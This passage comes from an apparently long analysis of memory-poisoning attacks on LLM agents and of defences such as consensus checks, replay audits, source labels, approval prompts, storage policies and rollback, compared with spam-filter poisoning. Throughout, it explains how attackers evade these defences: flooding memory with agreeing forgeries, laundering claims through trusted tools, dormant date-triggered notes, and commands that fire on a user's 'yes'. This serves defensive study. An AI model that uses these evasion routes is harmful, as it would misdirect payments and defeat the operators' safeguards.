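Wei and colleagues also tried replacing the model's judgement with a check that would need much less computation. It turned each chain of reasoning into a vector and rejected any that lay too far from the average, much like the distance filter for online learners. It failed at every threshold they tried, and the whole attack still succeeded at least 72% of the time. The average came from only four chains, including the poisoned one, so it was a poor guide to what is normal.

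The attack on the hospital agent succeeded less often when more memories were compared. It worked 42% of the time with two memories, 36% with four, and 4% with eight. More honest memories make a stronger consensus, at least while the attacker has planted only a few.

An attacker can respond by planting more entries. According to *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026), A-MemGuard works when few entries are poisoned but fails when an attacker floods the memory with forged entries that agree with one another, because they become the consensus. If the system follows a simple majority, an attacker needs three of four retrieved memories, or five of eight. A consensus check therefore makes volume matter again for an attacker who could otherwise rely on a single note, though the agent may supply some of that volume by copying poisoned notes.

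Flooding may also leave traces in the entries' metadata, the information stored alongside the text. Deshmukh and Das's *MemShield* uses this metadata to look for coordinated entries, rather than relying on the text alone. In principle, this could complement a consensus check, which would catch isolated entries while the metadata check caught floods.

Torres and colleagues object that A-MemGuard can't protect memories made of facts, because facts offer no comparable lines of reasoning. The objection is strong where only one note covers a subject. If a single note gives a supplier's address, the other retrieved notes might cover contract terms or last month's invoice, and none would contradict it. The adapted version of A-MemGuard in the *MemForm* benchmark (2026), for example, has to skip the check when there is only one record.

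If the memory does hold an older address, the two notes disagree, but a genuine change of address would also cause a disagreement. The conflict therefore doesn't show which note is right. A consensus check works better for records of how an agent performed similar tasks, where most past examples should agree, than for facts that can change overnight.

### What an impact test for memory would cost

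Another approach, based on RONI, is to run the agent on some tasks with and without a note and check whether the note makes the results worse. This would measure what the note does, so rewording it politely wouldn't help the attacker. But the test needs suitable tasks, a way to recognise a bad result, and a safe copy of the agent's tools, so that repeating a task doesn't repeat a real payment.

A bad result is harder to recognise in agent memory than it was in email. RONI used mail that already had labels, so a change in the filter's classification was clearly right or wrong. A useful note is supposed to change what an agent does. If a note says that a supplier has moved, the agent will send the next invoice to the new address whether or not the note is true, and the test can't distinguish the two cases without the real address. *MemLineage* (2026) makes a similar point about filters that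 read memories, which can't distinguish an agent's own summary of hostile text from a harmless summary.

The cost of testing a note depends on how many tasks have to run. Copying RONI exactly would mean running 50 tasks in each of five trials, both with and without the note, for a total of 500 runs per note. For a spam filter, 500 classifications take very little computing. For an agent, each run might take ten model calls, so one note would need 5,000 calls. If each call cost one cent, testing a note would cost $50. If the agent saved 20 notes a day, testing them all would cost $1,000 a day.

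Much of that work is unnecessary. If the agent reads a note only when a search returns it, the note can't affect tasks whose searches don't return it. The defender can run the searches first, which takes almost no compute, and then test only the tasks that would retrieve the note. The defender can also wait for a real request and rerun it several times, leaving out one retrieved note each time. The table compares these options, assuming that the agent retrieves five notes and makes ten model calls per run.

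| Test | Extra runs | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| New note, 50 tasks in each of five trials | 500 | 5,000 per note |
| New note, only the three tasks per trial that retrieve it | 30 | 300 per note |
| Real request, repeated without each note in turn | 5 | 50 per request |
| Real request, repeated for every other combination of notes | 31 | 310 per request |
| Real request, repeated 14 times without each note | 70 | 700 per request |

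The last row allows for chance. Suppose an agent has just misdirected a payment, and the poisoned note causes this one time in five, roughly the rate for plain attacks in MemoryDojo. If the defender removes an innocent note and tries again, the payment will go to the right place four times in five, and the defender will wrongly blame the innocent note. The defender needs 14 repetitions for a 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once while the poisoned note is still there.

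Testing a new note before storing it takes the least effort when the defender knows which tasks matter, but a dormant note may do nothing until the agent gets a task the defender didn't think of. Waiting to test the note until a real request arrives solves that problem, but makes every request slower and several times more expensive.

### Attempts in 2026

*Visual Inception* (2026) studies recommendation agents whose memories include images. It describes a defence that reruns the agent on real requests, leaving out one retrieved memory at a time, and measures how far the output changes. Several poisoned memories with the same goal reinforced one another, but the paper leaves testing memories together to future work because the number of combinations grows too fast. Five memories have 32 combinations, and 15 have 32,768.

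Gao and colleagues removed poisoned notes to explain their results, not to defend the agent. They already knew which notes were poisoned, and removing them corrected 89% to 96% of the corrupted answers. When a claim was spread over several notes, they removed all the pieces together. A defender who doesn't know which notes belong together would have to search for them.

*MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to RONI by testing memories after something has gone wrong. It replays each harmful event, leaving out one retrieved record at a time, and scores each record by how much its removal reduces the harm. An event with five retrieved records takes five replays, however large the memory is. *MemAudit* also scores records on whether they contradict similar ones, then deletes those with the highest combined scores.

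They tested it against MINJA on an agent that answers questions and another that shops online, each with three models. Poisoned records made up 15% to 20% of the memory. The table shows the range of attack success rates across the models.

| Agent | Before the audit | After deleting by replay score | After deleting by contradiction score | After deleting by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 50–70% | 28–34% | 32–49% | 0–10% |
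| Online shopping | 80–83% | 46–48% | 45–50% | 0% |

Many attacks still succeeded against replay alone, probably because removing one poisoned record changes little when another supports the same action. The combined score worked much better, but only with replay at its chosen weight of 0.6. At 0.4 or 0.8, between 19% and 40% of attacks still succeeded. A defender who didn't know the attack would have no obvious way to find the right weight.

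The method also stopped working abruptly as the attacker's share of the memory rose. When about a quarter of the records were poisoned, attacks succeeded 40% to 70% of the time on questions and 80% to 87% on shopping. At half or more, they almost always succeeded. Tan and colleagues explain that the poisoned records then support one another and no longer look unusual. As with A-MemGuard, an attacker can get past the defence by adding more entries, and here the share gives a rough idea of how many. A quarter is only a handful of records in the small memories used to test MINJA, but it would be 2,500 in a memory of 10,000. A much smaller number on the right subject might still be enough to fill the search results.

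Tan and colleagues write that their auditor doesn't know the attacker's goal, but their tests used that goal to define harm, which helped the auditor considerably. For the shopping agent, an event counted as harmful only if the agent bought the product the attacker was promoting. For the question-answering agent, harm meant choosing one of the answer labels introduced by the attack. A real auditor would have to recognise harm without such a definition, and it would have no event to replay if, for example, nobody noticed that an invoice had gone to the wrong address.

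## Do caps, source records and rollback still work?

Bursztein recommends three measures against classifier poisoning that don't depend on spotting the bad entries, which is useful because audits can miss harm that nobody noticed and detectors can miss politely worded lies. The operator limits how much of the training data a few users or IP addresses can supply, compares each new version of the classifier with the previous one before releasing it, and requires every version to correctly classify a fixed "golden" set of known attacks and normal content.

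### What the three measures cost a spammer

A contributor cap makes the attacker pay for identities as well as messages. If an attack needs *n* training examples, each identity can contribute at most *m*, and an identity costs *a*, the identities cost

$$C = a\left\lceil \frac{n}{m} \right\rceil$$

Suppose a spammer needs 10,000 "not spam" votes and the provider counts at most ten per account. The spammer then needs 1,000 accounts, which cost $1,370 at the lowest Gmail price quoted earlier and $8 at the 2014 Yahoo price. The cap is the same in both cases, so its strength depends almost entirely on the price of a new identity. It adds very little protection against a spammer who has already hijacked the accounts. Bursztein also observes that rate limits are a major reason a black market in accounts and IP addresses exists.

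Bursztein's alternative to a fixed cap is to give each further report from the same user less weight. If each report counts half as much as the one before, an account's total influence stays below that of two full reports. Honest users lose little influence because they seldom report anything.

Caps help least against a focused attack. Blocking a rival's bid takes about a hundred messages, so even if the filter learned from only one message per sender, the attacker would need about a hundred senders. At $1.37 each, they would cost about $137, which is trivial next to the value of a contract.

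Comparing versions slows down an attacker who wants a large change. If the operator investigates any release that changes more than 0.5% of verdicts, shifting 4% of them takes at least eight releases. With weekly retraining, the attacker has to keep supplying poison and replacing lost accounts for at least eight weeks. A fixed test set can catch this gradual drift because it stays the same across versions.

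Kaspersky, a security company, tried these ideas on its own product. Securelist's *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?* describes attacks on DeepQuarantine, a neural network that reads technical email headers and holds suspicious messages for a second scan. The simulated attacker sent obvious spam with headers resembling a rival company's, so that the network would quarantine the rival's real mail.

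This took about 5% of the training data, or 5 million messages out of 100 million. When the fake headers also contained a timestamp matching the day of the next release, 0.1% was enough. The network's precision and recall on the test data did not noticeably change in either case.

The rival's mail was too small a part of the total to affect those averages. If a company sends one in every million legitimate messages, a random test set of 10,000 has a 1% chance of containing any of its mail. Kaspersky's team had more success comparing how the old and new versions distributed their scores across legitimate mail, which revealed most of the attacks. But this comparison missed an attack with a timestamp a year in the future, because the network would behave normally until then. Securelist adds that a network of hijacked computers can get around limits on IP addresses, and that a fixed test set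 goes out of date as mail changes.

### Limiting how often one source can write

The equivalent for an agent is a cap on how many notes any one source can add to its memory. This cap doesn't stop an attacker who needs only one note, because the first note is always within the cap.

A cap may help against the repetition that makes a claim look important when an agent summarises a long conversation. A cap that counted sources instead of matching words would also cover paraphrased repeats. It is unclear how much a cap would help, because Dash and colleagues don't report how often agents stored the same claims when the claims appeared only once, and repetition made little difference in Mao and colleagues' experiments.

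The stronger case for a cap is that it would slow copying. In the earlier illustration, one poisoned note became 12 notes as the agent recorded its own poisoned actions. If the system counted those records against the original source and allowed two notes per source, the total would stop at two. The system could also cap retrieval, so that notes from one source took at most one of the top five places.

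An attacker can respond by repeating the same claim across several web pages or email addresses. In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, Yedidel Louck proposes counting only independent sources that the system already trusts, such as a company's own supplier register and a confirmation from a bank. Ten new web pages would then not count, so the attacker would have to compromise two trusted sources, which should cost far more than opening accounts.

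### Keeping the source attached to the note

All of this requires knowing where each claim came from, and agents often lose that information when they rewrite what they have read. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) describes a memory shared by several agents that stores the writing agent's name, the connection it used, its trust score at the time and a history of changes. An administrator can use these records to isolate everything one agent wrote. But if an honest agent copies a stranger's claim, the records name the honest agent as the writer, so recording who wrote each note isn't enough to trace the claim to its source.

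*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) reports a small artificial test of a memory system that limits how far a low-trust source can change an existing belief. A false claim from the web, that a project had moved to a different database, always succeeded against an ordinary memory and never against this one. When the same claim came through a trusted tool that had taken in the attacker's data, it succeeded every time. Tracing the claim to its original source brought the success rate back to zero. But the system also rejected a true correction from a low-trust source, while the ordinary memory accepted it.

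Louck's design keeps each note's source label in a separate record that the agent can't rewrite. The label depends on the channel the note came through, and anything derived from several sources gets the label of the least trusted one. The agent can mention an untrusted note in an answer. But it can't use a value from the note, such as a payment address, in a consequential action unless two independent trusted sources support the value or the user approves the specific action.

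On eight models, Louck compared this design with simpler versions of other defences. The "disguised" attacks hid the source through a summary, a trusted tool or several notes that agreed.

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Legitimate actions allowed, with trusted support | Legitimate actions allowed without asking, if only an untrusted source supports them |
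|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Score each note's content | 0% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Trace how each note was derived | 0% | 47% | 100% | 0% |
| Separate trusted and untrusted data within one session | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Louck's source labels | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The fourth row represents systems such as CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025. These systems label data by its origin and restrict what an agent can do with it during a session. Louck's version treats everything already in memory as clean, so it was bound to do no better than no defence. The row shows the danger of that assumption but doesn't test CaMeL itself.

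The zeros in the last row also follow largely from the design, because the benchmark supplied correct source labels. A model checker, a program that explores every possible state of a system, confirmed the rule holds in a model with three notes and two sessions. Louck extends the argument to larger systems partly by hand. These results all assume the labels are right when the system first assigns them.

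A more practical test used Mem0, the memory system that extracts and rewrites facts. Without a defence, attacks succeeded in half of 96 trials. With the labels in a separate record, none succeeded, and the agent still carried out 95 of 96 legitimate actions, the same number as without the defence. Provenance can therefore survive rewriting if the software stores it outside the text.

In everyday use, the labels may mark too much content as untrusted. Suppose an agent summarises ten items, each with an independent 10% chance of coming from an untrusted source. About 65% of the summaries would include at least one untrusted item and be labelled untrusted. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) warns that treating all derived content as untrusted could prevent much of an agent's useful work.

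Source labels also do little against "Summarize with AI" buttons, because the instructions these buttons plant would be labeled as coming from the user. Even if labeled correctly, the instructions could still influence advice, because Louck's rule restricts actions but not answers.

### Asking the user

When only an untrusted source supports an action, Louck's system asks the user to approve it. The approval covers one tool, recipient and amount, and works only once. If the recipient changes after the user agrees, the approval no longer applies.

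A vague question would give much less protection. One attack in Dash and colleagues' benchmark plants a command that takes effect when the user gives an ordinary reply such as "yes". An agent that asks "Shall I continue?" may therefore prompt the reply that triggers the command. If the agent instead shows the user the new payment address and the email it came from, the user can at least telephone the supplier.

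If 999 of every 1,000 confirmation requests are harmless, users will get used to approving them, an effect that Louck's success rates don't capture. An attacker also doesn't need to defeat the software if the user believes the false address. Users would find it easier to take requests seriously if they were limited to payments, new recipients and changes to security settings instead of appearing for every note.

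### Stricter rules about what to store

The user needs to approve less if the agent stores fewer dangerous notes. Torres and colleagues built three storage policies of increasing strictness, and the middle one shows how hard it is to write a good rule. A language model scores each candidate note between 0 and 1 for its usefulness *u*, reliability *r*, type *t* and source *o*. The software then calculates

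$$U = 0.6u + 0.4r, \qquad V = t\,(1-o)$$

and stores the note only if *U* is above 0.4 and *V* is below 0.6. *V* is meant to measure vulnerability. The type score is 1 for an instruction, 0.7 for a workflow, 0.5 for a preference, 0.1 for contact details and 0 for a fact. The source score ranges from 1 for the user to 0.2 for an untrusted email and 0 for an unknown source.

An instruction in an untrusted email has a *V* of 0.8, so the policy rejects it. A false payment address in the same email has a *V* of 0.08. If the model rates the address as essential but completely unreliable, *U* is 0.6 and the policy stores it. Preferences, contact details and facts cannot reach the limit for *V*, whoever sends them. This may help explain why the policy still admitted 70% to 84% of the attacks with Gemini-2.5-Flash.

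The strictest policy admitted an average of 15% of attacks on the three larger models. Under this policy, a model scores whether a note could redirect messages, leak information or permit an unauthorised action, and a bad score is enough to reject the note. Otherwise, the decision depends on the source, possible contradictions and several other points. A second model then reviews the scores and the source for signs that the message manipulated the first model.

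Torres and colleagues measured the loss of usefulness over a simulated working week that included changed deadlines and meetings. In the agent they examined most closely, the stricter settings typically lowered answer scores by 0.01 to 0.04 on a 0-to-1 scale. That loss is small, but a test for notes that might redirect something could also reject a genuine change of payment address, and five simulated days would include few such changes.

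### A second memory for security

Another approach leaves the agent's memory unrestricted and checks its actions separately. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory*, give a small model its own memory of security-relevant events. Before each of the agent's actions, the model updates this memory and decides whether to allow the action. For example, if the agent has just opened a confidential file and looked up an outside contact, the model can block an email that would send the file to that contact.

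The defence reduced the success rate of harmful requests split into innocent-looking steps from 100% to 8.3%. The agent still completed 94.4% of harmless tasks, although the test included only 18. The defence processed about 7,000 extra tokens per task. When attackers targeted both the security memory and the model that judged actions, their success rate rose to 12.5%.

Wang and colleagues explicitly exclude memory poisoning from the threats they address. In their design, the security memory starts empty, so it would have no record that a note retrieved today came from a stranger's email last month. It might still stop an obviously harmful action, but a payment to a supplier's supposed new address may look normal. Linking the security memory to source records could help, though its entries would then need the same protection as the agent's memory.

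### Testing a memory before using it

Operators could also apply Bursztein's other two measures to memory. After each batch of new notes, they would compare the memory with the previous version and test the agent on a fixed set of tasks before putting the new notes into use. Comparing versions is easier than with a neural network because a person can read which notes changed.

Researchers already use these techniques to measure attacks, but not as a check that every new batch must pass. Yang and colleagues compare copies of the memory from before and after a poisoned session to find which notes contain the attack. Their judge has the attacker's text. An operator wouldn't have it, and would see only a list of plausible new facts. Torres and colleagues save copies of the memory after the simulated week and test agents on fixed questions and tasks to measure how much their storage policies reduce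 usefulness.

A general test of memory would probably miss many attacks, as Kaspersky's standard tests did. In their experiment with a fuller memory, Yang and colleagues asked a held-out question about the harmless conversations. Poisoning made the answers less accurate in three of the five memory systems. It made no significant difference in Memora, even though the attack affected 45% of Memora's task sequences.

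Tests of specific high-value actions would be more useful. A company could keep 20 practice payments with known correct recipients and run them in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system that can't send real money. At the earlier rate of ten cents per run, one round would cost $2, and the 14 rounds needed to catch an occasional mistake would cost $28. The company could afford that once a day, but it would have to update the test set through a separate, trusted route whenever a recipient genuinely changed. An attacker could still choose a supplier outside the test set, or plant a note that takes effect only after a certain date.

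### What a commercial assistant offers

Microsoft lists four safeguards for Microsoft 365 Copilot and its Azure AI services: filtering known patterns of prompt injection, distinguishing the user's instructions from outside content, giving users control over stored memories, and monitoring for new kinds of attack. In Copilot, users can read their saved memories, delete individual ones or turn memory off. Microsoft says most AI assistants let users view their stored memories.

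Microsoft's list of safeguards doesn't include a limit on what one source can contribute, a visible record of where each memory came from, or a way to restore an earlier version. Microsoft doesn't publish how often its safeguards stop an attack. Its advice that users delete memories they don't remember creating is sensible, but it relies on them remembering what they told an assistant months ago.

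### Removing the poison afterwards

With SpamBayes, an administrator who finds the attack messages can undo the damage exactly. The filter stores counts, so the administrator can subtract the messages from the spam total and from the count of every word they contained. In the earlier rare-word example, subtracting the 100 attack messages lowers the word's raw score from 0.95 back to 0.17.

A neural network like DeepQuarantine has no separate count that can be subtracted to remove bad data, so the usual remedies are to retrain it without that data or return to an older version, which won't have learned from recent spam. Bursztein advises operators to make sure in advance that they can delay or stop the system while they investigate.

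An agent's note looks easier to repair, because someone can read and delete it. *MemSecBench* tested whether poisoned agents could clean up their own memories when each was given the same general request, which didn't identify the bad note. On average, the agents removed or neutralised the poison in 86.3% of cases, but they did so without losing any required harmless memory in only 56.1%.

The result depended heavily on the combination of agent and memory system. The table shows how often agents running GPT-5.5 removed the poison and kept all the required memories.

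| Memory system | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own files | 88% | 51% |
| Mem0 | 86% | 62% |
| Mem0 with linked entities | 87% | 35% |
| A-MEM | 93% | 24% |

A-MEM was the best choice for OpenClaw and the worst for Hermes, so a company can't judge from the memory system alone how easily it could recover.

Hiding a suspicious note from the agent may do less damage than deleting it, because an administrator could restore a note that was hidden by mistake. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) describes a system that suppresses poisoned notes this way. A group of agents using it completed 93% of their tasks while under attack, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the poison the system suppressed.

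*memorywire* (2026) reports a recovery test with 30 poisoned entries. Its score combines the share of poison removed (*E*), the share of useful memory kept (*K*) and the resistance to the poison coming back (*R*):

$$\text{score} = \frac{2EK}{E+K}\times R$$

Doing nothing scores zero because *E* is zero, and wiping the whole memory scores zero because *K* is zero. Content detectors scored only 0.036, while source records and rollback worked much better. But every automatic method that kept useful notes failed when a hostile instruction was part of an otherwise true note from a trusted source. *memorywire* sets such notes aside for a person to review.

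Deleting a note does not delete what the agent derived from it. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) lists summaries, search indexes and copies as places where deleted content can survive. A plan the agent is already following may contain it too. Procedures are even harder to clean up. Later steps can come to depend on the hostile one, as Dash and colleagues point out, so removing it may break the procedure.

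Rollback removes these leftovers if the administrator restores a copy of the whole memory, including its indexes and procedures, from before the attack, but it also removes everything legitimate the agent has learned since. If an agent saves 20 notes a day and the administrator discovers an attack after 30 days, rollback discards about 600 notes to remove perhaps one poisoned note and a few copies. A record of which notes came from which would let the administrator delete only the poisoned note and the notes derived from it. Without that record, the administrator could restore the old copy and rebuild the later notes from saved sessions, leaving out the attacker's text. This is the closest equivalent to retraining a filter, though any session in which the agent acted on the poisoned note would need to be handled separately.

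*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* recommends version history, expiry dates and rollback for agent memory, but notes that recovery becomes harder once an agent has passed its memories to other agents. Restoring one agent's memory doesn't change what those agents have stored, and they may send a false claim back to it.

Deleting a poisoned note may leave its source in place. If the poison came from a web page or an email in the user's inbox, the agent can read it again and store the same claim. The administrator therefore has to block the source too, which requires knowing where the note came from.
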